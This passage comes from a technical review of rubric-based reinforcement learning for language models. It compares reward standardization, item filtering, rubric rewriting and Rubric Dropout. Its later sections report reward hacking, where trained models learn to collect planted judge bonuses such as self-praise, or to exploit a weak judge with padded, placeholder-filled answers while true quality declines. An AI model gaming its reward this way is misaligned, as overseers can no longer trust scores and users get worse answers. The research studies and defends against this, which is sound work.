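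This comparison directly tests the prediction from variance share. If the two rewards were uncorrelated, the confidence reward, with 10 to 20 times the spread, would account for at least 99% of the variance. Each version had only one run, and the advantages differed slightly in size, because two uncorrelated standardized rewards, each with a weight of 0.5, have a combined spread of about 0.71 instead of 1 without a final rescaling. Neither weakness seems likely to explain a 20-point gap. Separate standardization alone didn't keep training stable. Without an extra penalty on certain tokens, the same model's GSM8K score fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260.

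*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect at Apple with three rewards for image captions: accuracy, coverage of a reference caption, and language quality. The effect occurred even though all three rewards ranged from 0 to 1, so a shared scale doesn't guarantee that rewards are balanced.

| Training of QwenVL2.5-3B | DCScore (accuracy and coverage) | CapArena (comparison with other captions) |
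|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | −34.0 |
| Rewards added first | 38.0 | −71.8 |
| Rewards standardized separately | 52.0 | −12.0 |

Adding the rewards before standardizing them left the model worse than no training. Standardizing each reward separately likely helped by preventing any reward from dominating just because its values were more spread out. Ye and colleagues instead argue that adding first hides differences between answers with the same total, but any sum does this, including a sum of separately standardized rewards.

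Yes/no rubric items can't produce imbalances like these by themselves, because the items that vary have spreads that are too similar. The result from Joarder and colleagues is a good reason to standardize separately when a developer adds a length penalty, a confidence score or a raw rating to a rubric, but it is weak evidence for standardizing the rubric's own items separately.

### Equalizing by reweighting, or changing only the divisor

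Ichihara and colleagues found that their translation model learned to favour readability over accuracy, and in 2025 they proposed MO-GRPO as a remedy. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the method automatically weights each reward according to its variance, so that the rewards contribute more equally. If each weight is one divided by the reward's standard deviation, the result matches separate standardization with equal weights, apart from the overall scale. Ichihara and colleagues also used fixed rewards. Equalizing rubric items this way would erase the point values that the rubric's author assigned.

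CorrGRPO, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, leaves the centred total alone and changes only the divisor. Where GRPO divides by the square root of the sum of all the covariances between rewards, CorrGRPO divides by the square root of the sum of all their correlations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sum_k \rho_{jk}}}.$$

Here $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between rewards $j$ and $k$, set to zero if either reward is constant. Within a group, every advantage is the GRPO advantage multiplied by the same positive number, so the balance between items stays the same, but the balance between groups changes. If only one item varies, the correlations sum to 1 and the advantages are the centred rewards.

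Applied to the warfarin rubric, this would preserve most of the difference in weight between emergency advice and headings. With rewards in points, the headings at stage two would produce advantages of ±0.5, and the answer that omits the emergency advice at stage three would get −7.4. That is about 15 times as large, compared with 2.6 times under standardization and 16.5 times without a divisor.

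Hu and colleagues didn't test rubrics. They used seven fixed rewards for programming, four for tool calling and two for agents that must resist malicious instructions. In programming, they compared the methods on four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, averaging the share of problems solved over four benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
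| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at three of the four sizes, so its advantage in the tool-calling and mathematics runs doesn't extend to every set of rewards. CorrGRPO scored 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO without rebalancing the rewards.

Some of that gain may come from smaller updates. The heaviest programming reward has a weight of 0.6 and is either earned or not, so its weighted standard deviation can't exceed 0.3, and the other rewards vary less. Unless some of the rewards are negatively correlated, CorrGRPO's advantages are at most 0.3 times as large as GRPO's. Hu and colleagues report that their models kept more varied output for longer, especially in the programming and agent tasks, and attribute part of the improvement to this. Smaller updates could also keep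 output varied for longer. A GRPO run with its advantages scaled down to match would help separate the two explanations.

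## Training experiments that rewrite items or filter groups

Reweighting items or standardizing them separately can't produce an update when all the answers in a group score the same on every item. These methods also can't stop a trivial item from determining the update when it is the only item whose scores differ, as at stage two of the warfarin example. To address these problems, researchers have changed which groups enter the update, the rubric items, or how the model produces its answers.

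### Filtering out tied groups

*DAPO* (2025), a training method for mathematics from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling prompts until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. As the model improves, more groups contain only right answers, which would otherwise leave fewer prompts to learn from and make each update noisier. The filter was the last of several changes added to GRPO one at a time, and it raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME from 42% to 50%. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, the filter raised the training objective but not accuracy, and it needed more sampling.

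The filter mainly increases the number of useful prompts per step. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that it biases training towards prompts of middling difficulty, because very hard and very easy prompts usually produce tied groups. But ordinary GRPO already has this bias, since tied groups contribute nothing to it apart from the KL penalty.

With a rubric, a group passes this filter if its answers' total scores differ at all. The stage-two warfarin group passes because half its answers use headings. *RuACT* also notes that the filter discards whole groups, while many constant items belong to groups whose totals still vary.

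Even so, in *RuACT*'s experiments with Qwen3-4B, a version of the filter averaged 47.8 on two medical benchmarks, compared with 45.6 for ordinary GRPO. Few groups should tie on a rubric of nine or ten items, so the source of a two-point gain is unclear. Ties may be more common than expected, or results may vary by a point or two between runs, as each method apparently had only one.

### RACE: similar answers or a weak rubric

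A filter can also require a minimum spread. Chen and colleagues use such a filter in RACE (Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution), where one Qwen3-8B model both answers prompts and writes the rubrics for them. The training program sorts each group as follows.

1. It calculates the spread of the scores and the share of answer pairs with nearly equal scores. A group counts as uninformative if its spread is 0.03 or less, or if at least 70% of its pairs nearly tie. The program adjusts both thresholds during training.
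2. For an uninformative group, it measures how much the texts differ in wording and in meaning. If they are alike in both, it leaves the group out of the update.
3. If the texts do differ, it treats the rubric as the problem. It leaves the group out of the update and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers for training the rubric writer.
4. It trains on all other groups in the usual way.

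On a scale from 0 to 1, the warfarin group has a spread of 0.066 at stage one and 0.024 at stage two. RACE's starting threshold would therefore leave out the group in which only headings vary.

To train the rubric writer, the model proposes eight rubrics for each stored prompt, and the judge scores the two stored answers under each of them. If the gap between the answers was $m_{\text{old}}$ under the old rubric and is $m$ under the new one, the new rubric's reward is

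$$\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},$$

limited to between −1 and 1. A rubric gets the maximum reward once it separates the answers by as much as the old one did, or by 0.05 if the old gap was smaller. Separating them further earns nothing, which is odd for a method meant to sharpen rubrics. The reward also takes the old rubric's order as correct, although that rubric barely separated the answers. When they tied exactly, a fixed rule decides which one counts as better. Such cases are probably uncommon, since Chen and colleagues found gaps below 0.025 in only about 5% of the cases they analysed.

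RACE switches from answers to rubrics when about 40% of recent groups have high scores with a spread of 0.06 or less. It switches back when the rubric rewards stop improving. One prompt asked for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. EvoLM, a similar system that switches every 50 steps, produced a rubric that required the correct maximum area. RACE's rubric required an answer of 144 square units and an explanation of why the best rectangle is a square.

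RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. Both made 500 updates on answers, but RACE needed only 200 on rubrics, against EvoLM's 500. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0 |
| Thresholds stay at their starting values | 72.1 |
| Rubric writer trains on random cases | 71.4 |
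| Switches every 50 steps, groups still sorted | 71.3 |
| Only a filter for tied groups | 70.9 |
| No groups left out of answer training | 70.8 |

Filtering only the tied groups scored about the same as filtering none, as expected from the algebra when the program doesn't sample replacements, although the two versions also train the rubric writer differently. The 2.2 points that RACE loses without filtering would then come mostly from groups with tiny score differences, which standardization turns into full-sized advantages.

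However, the adjustable thresholds make this explanation doubtful. The program loosens them whenever it leaves out more than 20% of groups. Exact ties alone made up 24.5% of groups, so the program should have kept loosening the thresholds until it left out few near ties.

RACE is also sensitive to its settings. Lowering the 20% target to 10% reduced the average benchmark score to 71.4, about as much as removing a component. Two-thirds of that drop came from a single reasoning benchmark. The rubrics also didn't stop rewards from converging, as the average spread fell from 0.073 to 0.064 during training.

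Rubrics that are better at distinguishing better answers from worse ones don't necessarily train a better model. Rubric-ARM, another method in the comparison, scored 56.1 on RewardBench2, a test of choosing the better answer, while RACE scored 49.2. But the model trained with Rubric-ARM averaged only 70.8 on the eight benchmarks.

### Writing new items from the model's own answers

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that searches for sources and writes reports. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses web search results to write permanent rubric items for most prompts. At each training step, it also reads all the answers to a prompt and writes up to five new items about differences the rubric misses. The new items can reward a strength or penalize a fault.

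After the judge scores the answers, the training program calculates the standard deviation of each added item's scores across the group. It deletes the added items with no variation, keeps a limited number of those that vary most, and exempts the permanent items from this filter. The ranking favours items that split the group evenly, much as DIVA does, and does not account for their importance.

Shao and colleagues show why new items can be useful by training a model on a single prompt, which asked for a survey of a research field. The only initial item required the answer to mention the first paper on the topic. Some answers unexpectedly consisted of Python code, which that item couldn't penalize. GPT-4.1 added items that penalized irrelevant code, and code answers became less common than in a run without new items.

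In the main experiments, removing the new items lowered the average score across three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened during training. But Shao and colleagues didn't test new items without the deletion rule, so the gain may come from the items' content instead of how much they vary. Content clearly matters, because with fixed rubrics, items based on a search led to an average score of 56.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for items a model wrote without searching.

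*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) adds items without filtering them by spread. Its method, OnlineRubrics, compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the human-written rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted items. Another call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new items.

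A difference between two versions of a model may not be a difference among the current model's answers. If every current answer shows the improvement, the new item is saturated and has no effect. Taking the earlier answers from the previous training step should reduce this risk compared with taking them from the untrained model, but the two choices gave similar results. The table shows the version that uses the previous step, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on general prompts:

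| Items used in training | Held-out human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus items from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus items from comparisons | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Comparing answers made little difference to the rubric score but improved results on the outside benchmarks. The gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so length probably explains much of it.

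Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from an incomplete rubric. For one prompt, let $U$ be the reward from a complete rubric and $R$ the reward from the actual one, with expected gradients $g_U$ and $g_R$. Their proof gives

$$\|g_U-g_R\| \;\le\; C\cdot \mathrm{SD}(U-R) \;\le\; C\sum_{j\ \text{missing}}|w_j|,$$

where $C$ measures the typical size of the gradient of log-probability. They emphasize the right-hand limit, which depends on the total weight of the missing items. The middle expression is more informative here, because it depends on how much the missing points vary between answers. A missing item that every answer would meet causes no error, however heavy it is. The proof also assumes that any added items belong in the complete rubric, which a model's suggestions may not.

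### RuACT: splitting mastered items and teaching missed ones

*RuACT* treats saturated and uniformly failed items differently. For a saturated item, a language model proposes finer sub-items without seeing the answers. The judge marks the answers on each proposal, and the training program keeps up to three that vary within the group. The original item keeps half its weight, and the sub-items share the other half. If $c_{ik}$ is the verdict on sub-item $k$ and there are $m$ of them, item $j$ contributes

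$$w_j\Bigl[\tfrac12 v_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} c_{ik}\Bigr]$$

to answer $i$'s points. At stage two of the warfarin example, suppose half the answers urge emergency care in their first sentence, whether or not they use headings. A sub-item that asks for this would get 5 of the 10 points for emergency care. The headings' share of the variance would fall from 100% to 4%, which no reweighting of the original items could achieve.

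Most proposed sub-items fail the check. Of 93,523 candidates, 64% received the same verdict on all eight answers, and the program eventually kept 21%.

Variation alone isn't enough, as a further test on 300 groups shows. A separate judge compared pairs of answers, and *RuACT* measured how often the rewards agreed with it, giving half credit when the rewards tied:

| Rubric | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the judge |
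|---|---|---|
| Original items | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With sub-items | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled sub-items | 90.4% | 53.6% |

Shuffled sub-items separated the most answers but agreed least with the judge, so selecting items only for their spread could make the reward worse.

*RuACT* uses the earlier finding that the model can usually meet items that every answer fails if the prompt states them. It puts the highest-weighted failed items, up to three, in the prompt and samples one guided answer. If this answer scores higher than all eight ordinary ones, *RuACT* takes the best ordinary answer and calculates which next words the model would favour at each point with the added items in the prompt. It then trains the model to favour the same words without those items. Only 45% of guided answers outscored all the ordinary ones. The rest often fell short because meeting the added items made the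 answer worse in other ways.

*RuACT* followed 931 of the failed items through training to see whether the model learned them. After 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, the model met 35.0% of these items in at least one of eight unguided answers, compared with 42.9% under the full method.

The experiments include a control that multiplies each item's weight by $1+2\bar v_j(1-\bar v_j)$, so an evenly split item gains 50% and a constant item gains nothing. It follows POW3R's idea but recalculates the weights for each group. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

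| Training | ResearchQA | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.8 | 56.5 |
| Reweighting control | 65.0 | 57.3 |
| Sub-items only | 64.6 | 57.3 |
| Teaching failed items only | 66.1 | 57.6 |
| Both | 69.4 | 59.1 |

The full method beat reweighting by 1.8 points, and by 2.3 when a different judge scored the same answers. But each half of the method alone did about as well as reweighting. Most of the full method's lead comes from ResearchQA, where it gained 4.6 points over GRPO, while one half alone gained 1.3 and the other lost 0.2. On the other three benchmarks, its lead over reweighting averages 1.0 point. A second run would show whether the two halves reinforce each other.

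### Steering the answers towards a weak ability

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also helps the model produce answers it rarely writes unaided. Its method, RSRL, sorts rubric items from different science questions into six shared abilities, such as designing experiments. Before each update, the model writes four trial answers. If few or none of them earn points on the model's weakest ability, RSRL steers half of the eight training answers towards words that a description of that ability makes more likely. It then weights the answers to correct for the steering.

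With Qwen3-4B, RSRL beat a baseline that standardizes items separately by 1.8 to 2.6 points on three science benchmarks and tied with it on a fourth. In a test on 128 questions, removing the steering lowered RSRL's score from 55.4 to 48.4. Something other than steering probably accounts for much of this drop, because the simpler baseline scored 54.3 on the same questions without steering, and steering barely changed the answers. It raised the score on the weak ability by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 at its basic strength, and by 0.013 at four times that strength.

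### Lapses and changes to the target

Deleting a saturated item saves judge calls, but it removes the protection against later lapses that the emergency-care item provided at stage three of the warfarin example.

The methods differ in how much of this protection they keep. DAPO's filter doesn't change the rubric, so a group with a lapse still passes the filter and the model learns from it. RuACT splits only saturated items, so an item with even one failure keeps its full original weight. OnlineRubrics keeps all the human-written items. DR Tulu keeps its permanent items but drops an added item that penalizes irrelevant code once no answer contains any. If such code returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it and write the item again. A rare omission, such as leaving out emergency advice, would be harder to detect than irrelevant code.

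RACE gives the weakest protection because the model writes a new rubric each time it trains on a prompt, and nothing requires it to repeat an item. RACE also discards a group of answers when too many pairs tie, which can remove a group that contains a lapse. If one of eight answers omits the emergency advice and the other seven score the same, 21 of the 28 pairs tie. This is 75%, above the starting threshold of 70%, so the group doesn't train the model to avoid the omission. This may only be a problem early in training, because the program would probably loosen the threshold.

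New items also change what the model learns to do. Rezaei and colleagues print the rubric for a chemistry question about making a compound from glyoxal. The human-written items that reward good behaviour are worth 51 points. Another 13 items, worth 43 points or 46% of the new total, came from comparisons with the untrained model, and the chemist who wrote the original rubric did not choose their weights. One of them largely repeats a 5-point requirement to start from glyoxal and adds 4 points for it. Others reward a concise answer, a detailed purification strategy and advice on scaling up production, which may be hard to combine.

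A changing rubric also makes the training reward harder to interpret, since a rise may reflect better answers or easier items. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training rewards didn't always do best on outside benchmarks, though differences between judges may also be part of the reason.

*RuACT* caps the combined points for an original item and its sub-items at the number the item's author assigned, but a language model determines what half of those points reward. For example, a physician might assign 10 points for urging emergency care, and the model might shift 5 of them to putting that advice in the first sentence. The physician might agree that the advice belongs there but prefer to give those 5 points for naming the warning signs.

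## Checks by a stronger judge on what the varying items teach

The methods described so far treat variation in an item's verdicts as a sign that the item can teach the model something. However, verdicts can also vary when the answers are equally good. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

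$$\text{score}(y) = \text{true quality}(y) + \text{bias}(y) + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the part of a judge's score that depends on features of the answer unrelated to quality, such as self-praise. Noise is the part that would change if the judge read the same answer again. Real differences in quality, bias and noise can each make an item's score vary within a group. GRPO can't distinguish between them, but a more accurate judge can, at least partly.

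### Why random errors add noise and consistent errors add direction

Suppose all eight answers in a group meet an item, and the judge wrongly fails such answers 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. In a group of sixteen, it is 56%. Rubrics in *RuACT* had about 3.4 saturated items on average. With that many, about 75% of groups of eight would contain at least one false failure.

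A single judge error can dominate the update. If the judge wrongly fails answer 1 on emergency care at stage two of the warfarin example, the advantages are exactly those of stage three, and answer 1 gets −2.62.

These errors average out over many groups if their probability doesn't depend on anything else in the answer. Let $a$ be the chance that the judge passes an answer that fails the item, and $b$ the chance that it fails an answer that meets it. The judged pass rate and its gradient are

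$$\tilde p = a + (1-a-b)\,p, \qquad \nabla\tilde p = (1-a-b)\,\nabla p .$$

For a saturated item, $\nabla p$ is zero, so false failures have no average effect before the division by the spread. For a varying item, a judge that wrongly fails 5% of passing responses and wrongly passes 5% of failing ones shortens the average step by 10% without changing its direction. Dividing by the spread does further harm, because a false failure on a heavily weighted item also shrinks the influence of every other item in that group.

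Consistent errors behave differently. Write $e(y)$ for the average amount by which the judge's verdict on answer $y$ exceeds the correct one. The item's expected gradient is then proportional to

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[v(y)] + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[e(y)].$$

If the judge is more lenient towards answers that open with a bulleted summary, the second term points towards such summaries. Sampling more answers makes that direction clearer instead of averaging it out.

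Random errors can still distort the advantages in a single group. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses their effect on GRPO as an answer's own error minus the group's average error, a difference that can reverse the sign of an advantage. If the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as the true rewards, an answer whose true reward is one standard deviation above the mean of a large group gets a negative advantage about 16% of the time.

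Repeated judging can measure this kind of error. Yazdani and colleagues collected three independent verdicts on each item and answer, and on average 1.27% of verdicts disagreed with the consensus. At that rate, about 10% of groups of eight answers would contain an error on any given saturated item. But this test can't detect mistakes that the judge makes every time.

Comparing items with each other doesn't always help either. The statistical model from Yazdani and colleagues handled errors on a subset of items well, but did slightly worse than a simple count of items met when the errors favoured longer answers. Comparison can reveal a few unreliable items, but probably not a bias towards longer answers that affects every item.

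### Biases planted on purpose

Wang and colleagues added known biases to the reward to see how a model learns a judge's bias. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and raised the reward by 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. This bonus works like a rubric item unrelated to quality. They tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench.

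In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the score excluding the bonus levelled off or fell. The model that learned to praise itself on HealthBench prompts fell from 42.8 on HealthBench before training to 36.1 after, while training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

The other two runs used blessings in instruction following and the special format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's answers rarely showed these features. That fits the algebra, since a bonus that no answer in the group earns cancels, like any item that every answer fails. A judge's bias therefore does no harm of this kind until some answer triggers it.

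The model began exploiting the bonus between step 68 and step 478. It took longest with self-praise, which early in training was less common in good answers than in poor ones. Self-praise therefore had a negative covariance with the rest of the reward, which reduced its variance share. With only six successful runs, the link between variance share and when exploitation begins is tentative.

### Which items a weak judge wrongly credits

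Mahmoud and colleagues studied biases that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each domain. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the answers to 300 test prompts. For the main measure, they took the items that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share of their weight that all three panel members rejected.

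With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged most of what the model appeared to be learning to be wrong. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

HealthBench scores showed the same pattern as the panel's results. Under the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

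A language model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited items by the judge's mistake. The examples here are invented for the warfarin prompt:

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a two-part requirement | 33% | The item asks for emergency care and a warning not to drive; the answer gives no warning |
| Accepts the right topic without the specific claim | 21% | The answer discusses painkillers in general |
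| Infers a claim the answer never makes | 18% | The answer says to stop the ibuprofen but doesn't mention warfarin |
| Accepts a claim without the required reason | 17% | The answer calls the bleeding dangerous but doesn't explain why |
| Accepts a related idea | 8% | The item asks about internal bleeding; the answer mentions bruises |
| Accepts too short a list | 3% | The item asks for three warning signs; the answer gives two |

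The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions barely changed during training.

Mistakes like these can turn a uniformly failed item into a varying one. Suppose none of the eight answers at stage two names the drug interaction, but the judge accepts a vague remark about painkillers in two of them, one with headings and one without. The 7-point item now accounts for 97% of the variance. The two vague answers get advantages of +1.87 and +1.55, and the other six get negative ones. POW3R, DIVA and any filter that keeps varying items would treat this item as informative.

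The panel isn't a perfect reference. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (macro-F1, a balanced measure of accuracy, was about 80 for all of them). Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored only a few points lower (76 in medicine and 75 in science), but training with it as the judge gave much worse results, presumably because training pushes the model toward answers that the judge scores wrongly.

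Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's requirements. In all four runs, it stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end.

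### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

A model can learn the wrong thing even when the judge's verdicts are accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

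Items that ask for something to be present held 90% of the weight in these rubrics, and items that ask for something to be absent, such as false statements, held 9%. Training raised the score on presence items from 27.6% to 42.5% and lowered the score on absence items from 51.6% to 49.6%, while answers became nearly three times as long. The evidence is correlational, but it matches the loss of conciseness that led Xia and colleagues to develop FRDA. Scores on a presence item can vary because some answers really contain more, but the longer answers can still be worse.

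### Rubric Dropout

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout, which removes a random fraction $f$ of the rubric items from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining items, since using different items would make their rewards incomparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric, and the method requires no extra judge calls.

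Their theoretical argument concerns the centred reward before standardization. If each item stays with probability $1-f$, and $u_i$ is answer $i$'s centred total in points under the full rubric, the centred total after dropout has

$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\,(v_{ij}-\bar v_j)^2 .$$

Dropout therefore doesn't change the average direction, but it adds noise, mostly to answers whose lead comes from one heavy item. Suppose two answers are each 6 points above the group's mean, one because of a single item and the other because of six items that contribute a point each. With half the items dropped, both leads average 3 points. The single-item lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3. The six-item lead has a standard deviation of 1.2 and almost always stays above 0.

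The noise affects an honest answer that is the only one to name the drug interaction as much as it affects one that has found a trick, and Yang and colleagues present the argument only as motivation. Standardization may add a more useful effect that the argument leaves out. When only one item varies, as at stage two, dropping half the items leaves the group tied half the time, which halves its average advantages. A group with many overlapping varying items loses much less, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the advantages to full size. In their earlier test, dropping half the items removed only 20% of the reward's variance, which corresponds to a loss of about 11% in the average advantage. Dropout should therefore reduce the influence of groups that differ on one trivial item.

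### Results under the stronger judge

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both graded the model's answers on a benchmark with different rubrics. The benchmark was HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, for models trained on medical rubrics and ResearchQA for those trained on scientific rubrics.

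With the plain weighted sum and the 8B model, both judges' scores rose at first. On the medical pair, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On the science pair, the stronger judge's score dropped about 22 points from its peak.

A fixed difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The errors were also almost all in one direction. In the medical answers at step 600, 41.5% of all items were credited by the training judge but rejected by the stronger judge, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. These findings point to exploitation rather than random error, although the stronger judge could have become less accurate as the answers changed. On the science pair, every late answer from the plain run reached the length limit,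 so truncation may explain part of the fall.

These are the 8B model's medical results, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Training | Stronger judge's score | Over-credited items | Gap between the judges' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 28.2 | 40.4% | 40.3 |
| 20% of items dropped | 28.7 | 39.5% | 40.2 |
| 30% dropped | 29.2 | 38.9% | 38.7 |
| 40% dropped | 28.5 | 38.5% | 41.3 |
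| 50% dropped | 30.1 | 37.2% | 38.4 |
| 60% dropped | 27.7 | 37.8% | 42.6 |
| POW3R | 27.0 | 42.2% | 40.2 |

The peak scores were nearly equal, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. The gains were larger in science, where dropping half the items raised the 8B model's late score from 50.4 to 57.4. Across three model sizes, two domains and two dropout rates, dropout beat the plain sum in eleven of twelve comparisons and tied in the other.

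Individual differences in score are less certain, because nearly every result comes from one run. The exception is the 4B medical model with half the items dropped, which scored 26.2 and 23.1 in two runs, compared with 23.2 for the plain sum. The main results include only the 26.2. The 7-point gain in science is much larger than the 3.1-point gap between those two runs, but the 2-point gain in the table is smaller than it.

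The Block Dropout variant drops similarly worded items together. If two items state the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes the requirement only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time when they are dropped together. Yang and colleagues report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of model size and domain, but the largest gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two 4B runs. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout was 1.1 points behind.

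### Why POW3R did worse here

POW3R had the lowest late score in the table and the most over-credited items, yet it beat the plain sum in all six of its developers' own settings. The experiments differ in many ways:

| | POW3R's own experiments | Comparison with Rubric Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Training rubrics | HealthBench and an image-and-text dataset | Automatically generated medical rubrics |
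| Training judge | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-4o-mini |
| Evaluating judge | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Test | Unseen prompts from the same datasets | A different benchmark |
| Training length | Up to 664 steps | 600 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.0000003 | 0.000001 |
| Rubric categories | Yes | No |
| Item factors | Change slowly between epochs | Recalculated for each group |
| Runs per reward | Three | One |

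The step counts are similar, but the learning rate in the second experiment was more than three times as high, so the model probably moved further from its starting point. The second experiment also used a weaker training judge. In POW3R's own experiments, both judges came from the same family and could share biases. If they do, a higher score might partly reflect the model exploiting those biases. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that any consistent bias in the verdicts affects where POW3R shifts weight.

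The version of POW3R also matters. Yang and colleagues had no category labels, so their version lacked the category balancing that accounted for almost half of POW3R's original gain. Their version also let an item's factor jump straight to its upper or lower limit, whereas in the original the factor approaches those limits gradually.

Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R concentrates pressure on the items the model is learning to game. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the algebra makes it doubtful as an explanation for the late decline. By steps 400 to 600, the training judge was awarding about 98% of the points on training prompts. With 30 equally weighted items and 16 answers, about 10 of the 480 verdicts are unmet, so at most about 10 items can vary. Under POW3R's settings, all of those items reach the upper limit of 1.5, so a typical late group gets the same advantages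 as under the plain sum, as at stage one of the warfarin example.

POW3R could still have had an effect earlier in training, on prompts with lower scores, or through unequal weights. But its best score, 31.0, almost matched the plain sum's 31.2, so the two runs separated mainly after the peak, when the reweighting should have mattered least. The gap between the two judges' scores was also no larger for POW3R than for the plain sum. Since two identical 4B runs differed by 3.1 points, POW3R's 1.2-point deficit could easily be due to chance.

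### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would be to train the same model on the same categorized rubrics with three rewards: the plain sum, the category-balanced reward and POW3R as published. Each reward would need at least three runs with a weak training judge and at least three with a strong one. Throughout training, a judge from another model family would grade responses to unseen prompts from the training datasets and to an outside benchmark. If reweighting amplifies the judge's errors, POW3R should fall behind the category-balanced reward under the weak judge but not under the strong one. If it falls behind under both, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

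Another test, which needs no new training, is to have the stronger judge grade saved groups of responses item by item. This would show how much of POW3R's extra weight goes to items whose variation disappears under that judge. Comparing each method's advantages with those computed from the stronger judge's verdicts would then show whether reweighting makes the update more or less accurate.

Changing the judge also changes how many items vary, so the training test would have to record that too. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 4B model with judges of four sizes, each a small classifier reading a language model's internal states. The 8B judge was the most accurate on fixed answers, but the model trained with it had the lowest rubric score, 0.506, compared with 0.643 for the model trained with the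 1.7B judge. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judges gave so many answers nearly full marks that too little variation remained within each group. The same problem could make a strong judge look less useful for training than a weak one, because its scores would vary less within each group.
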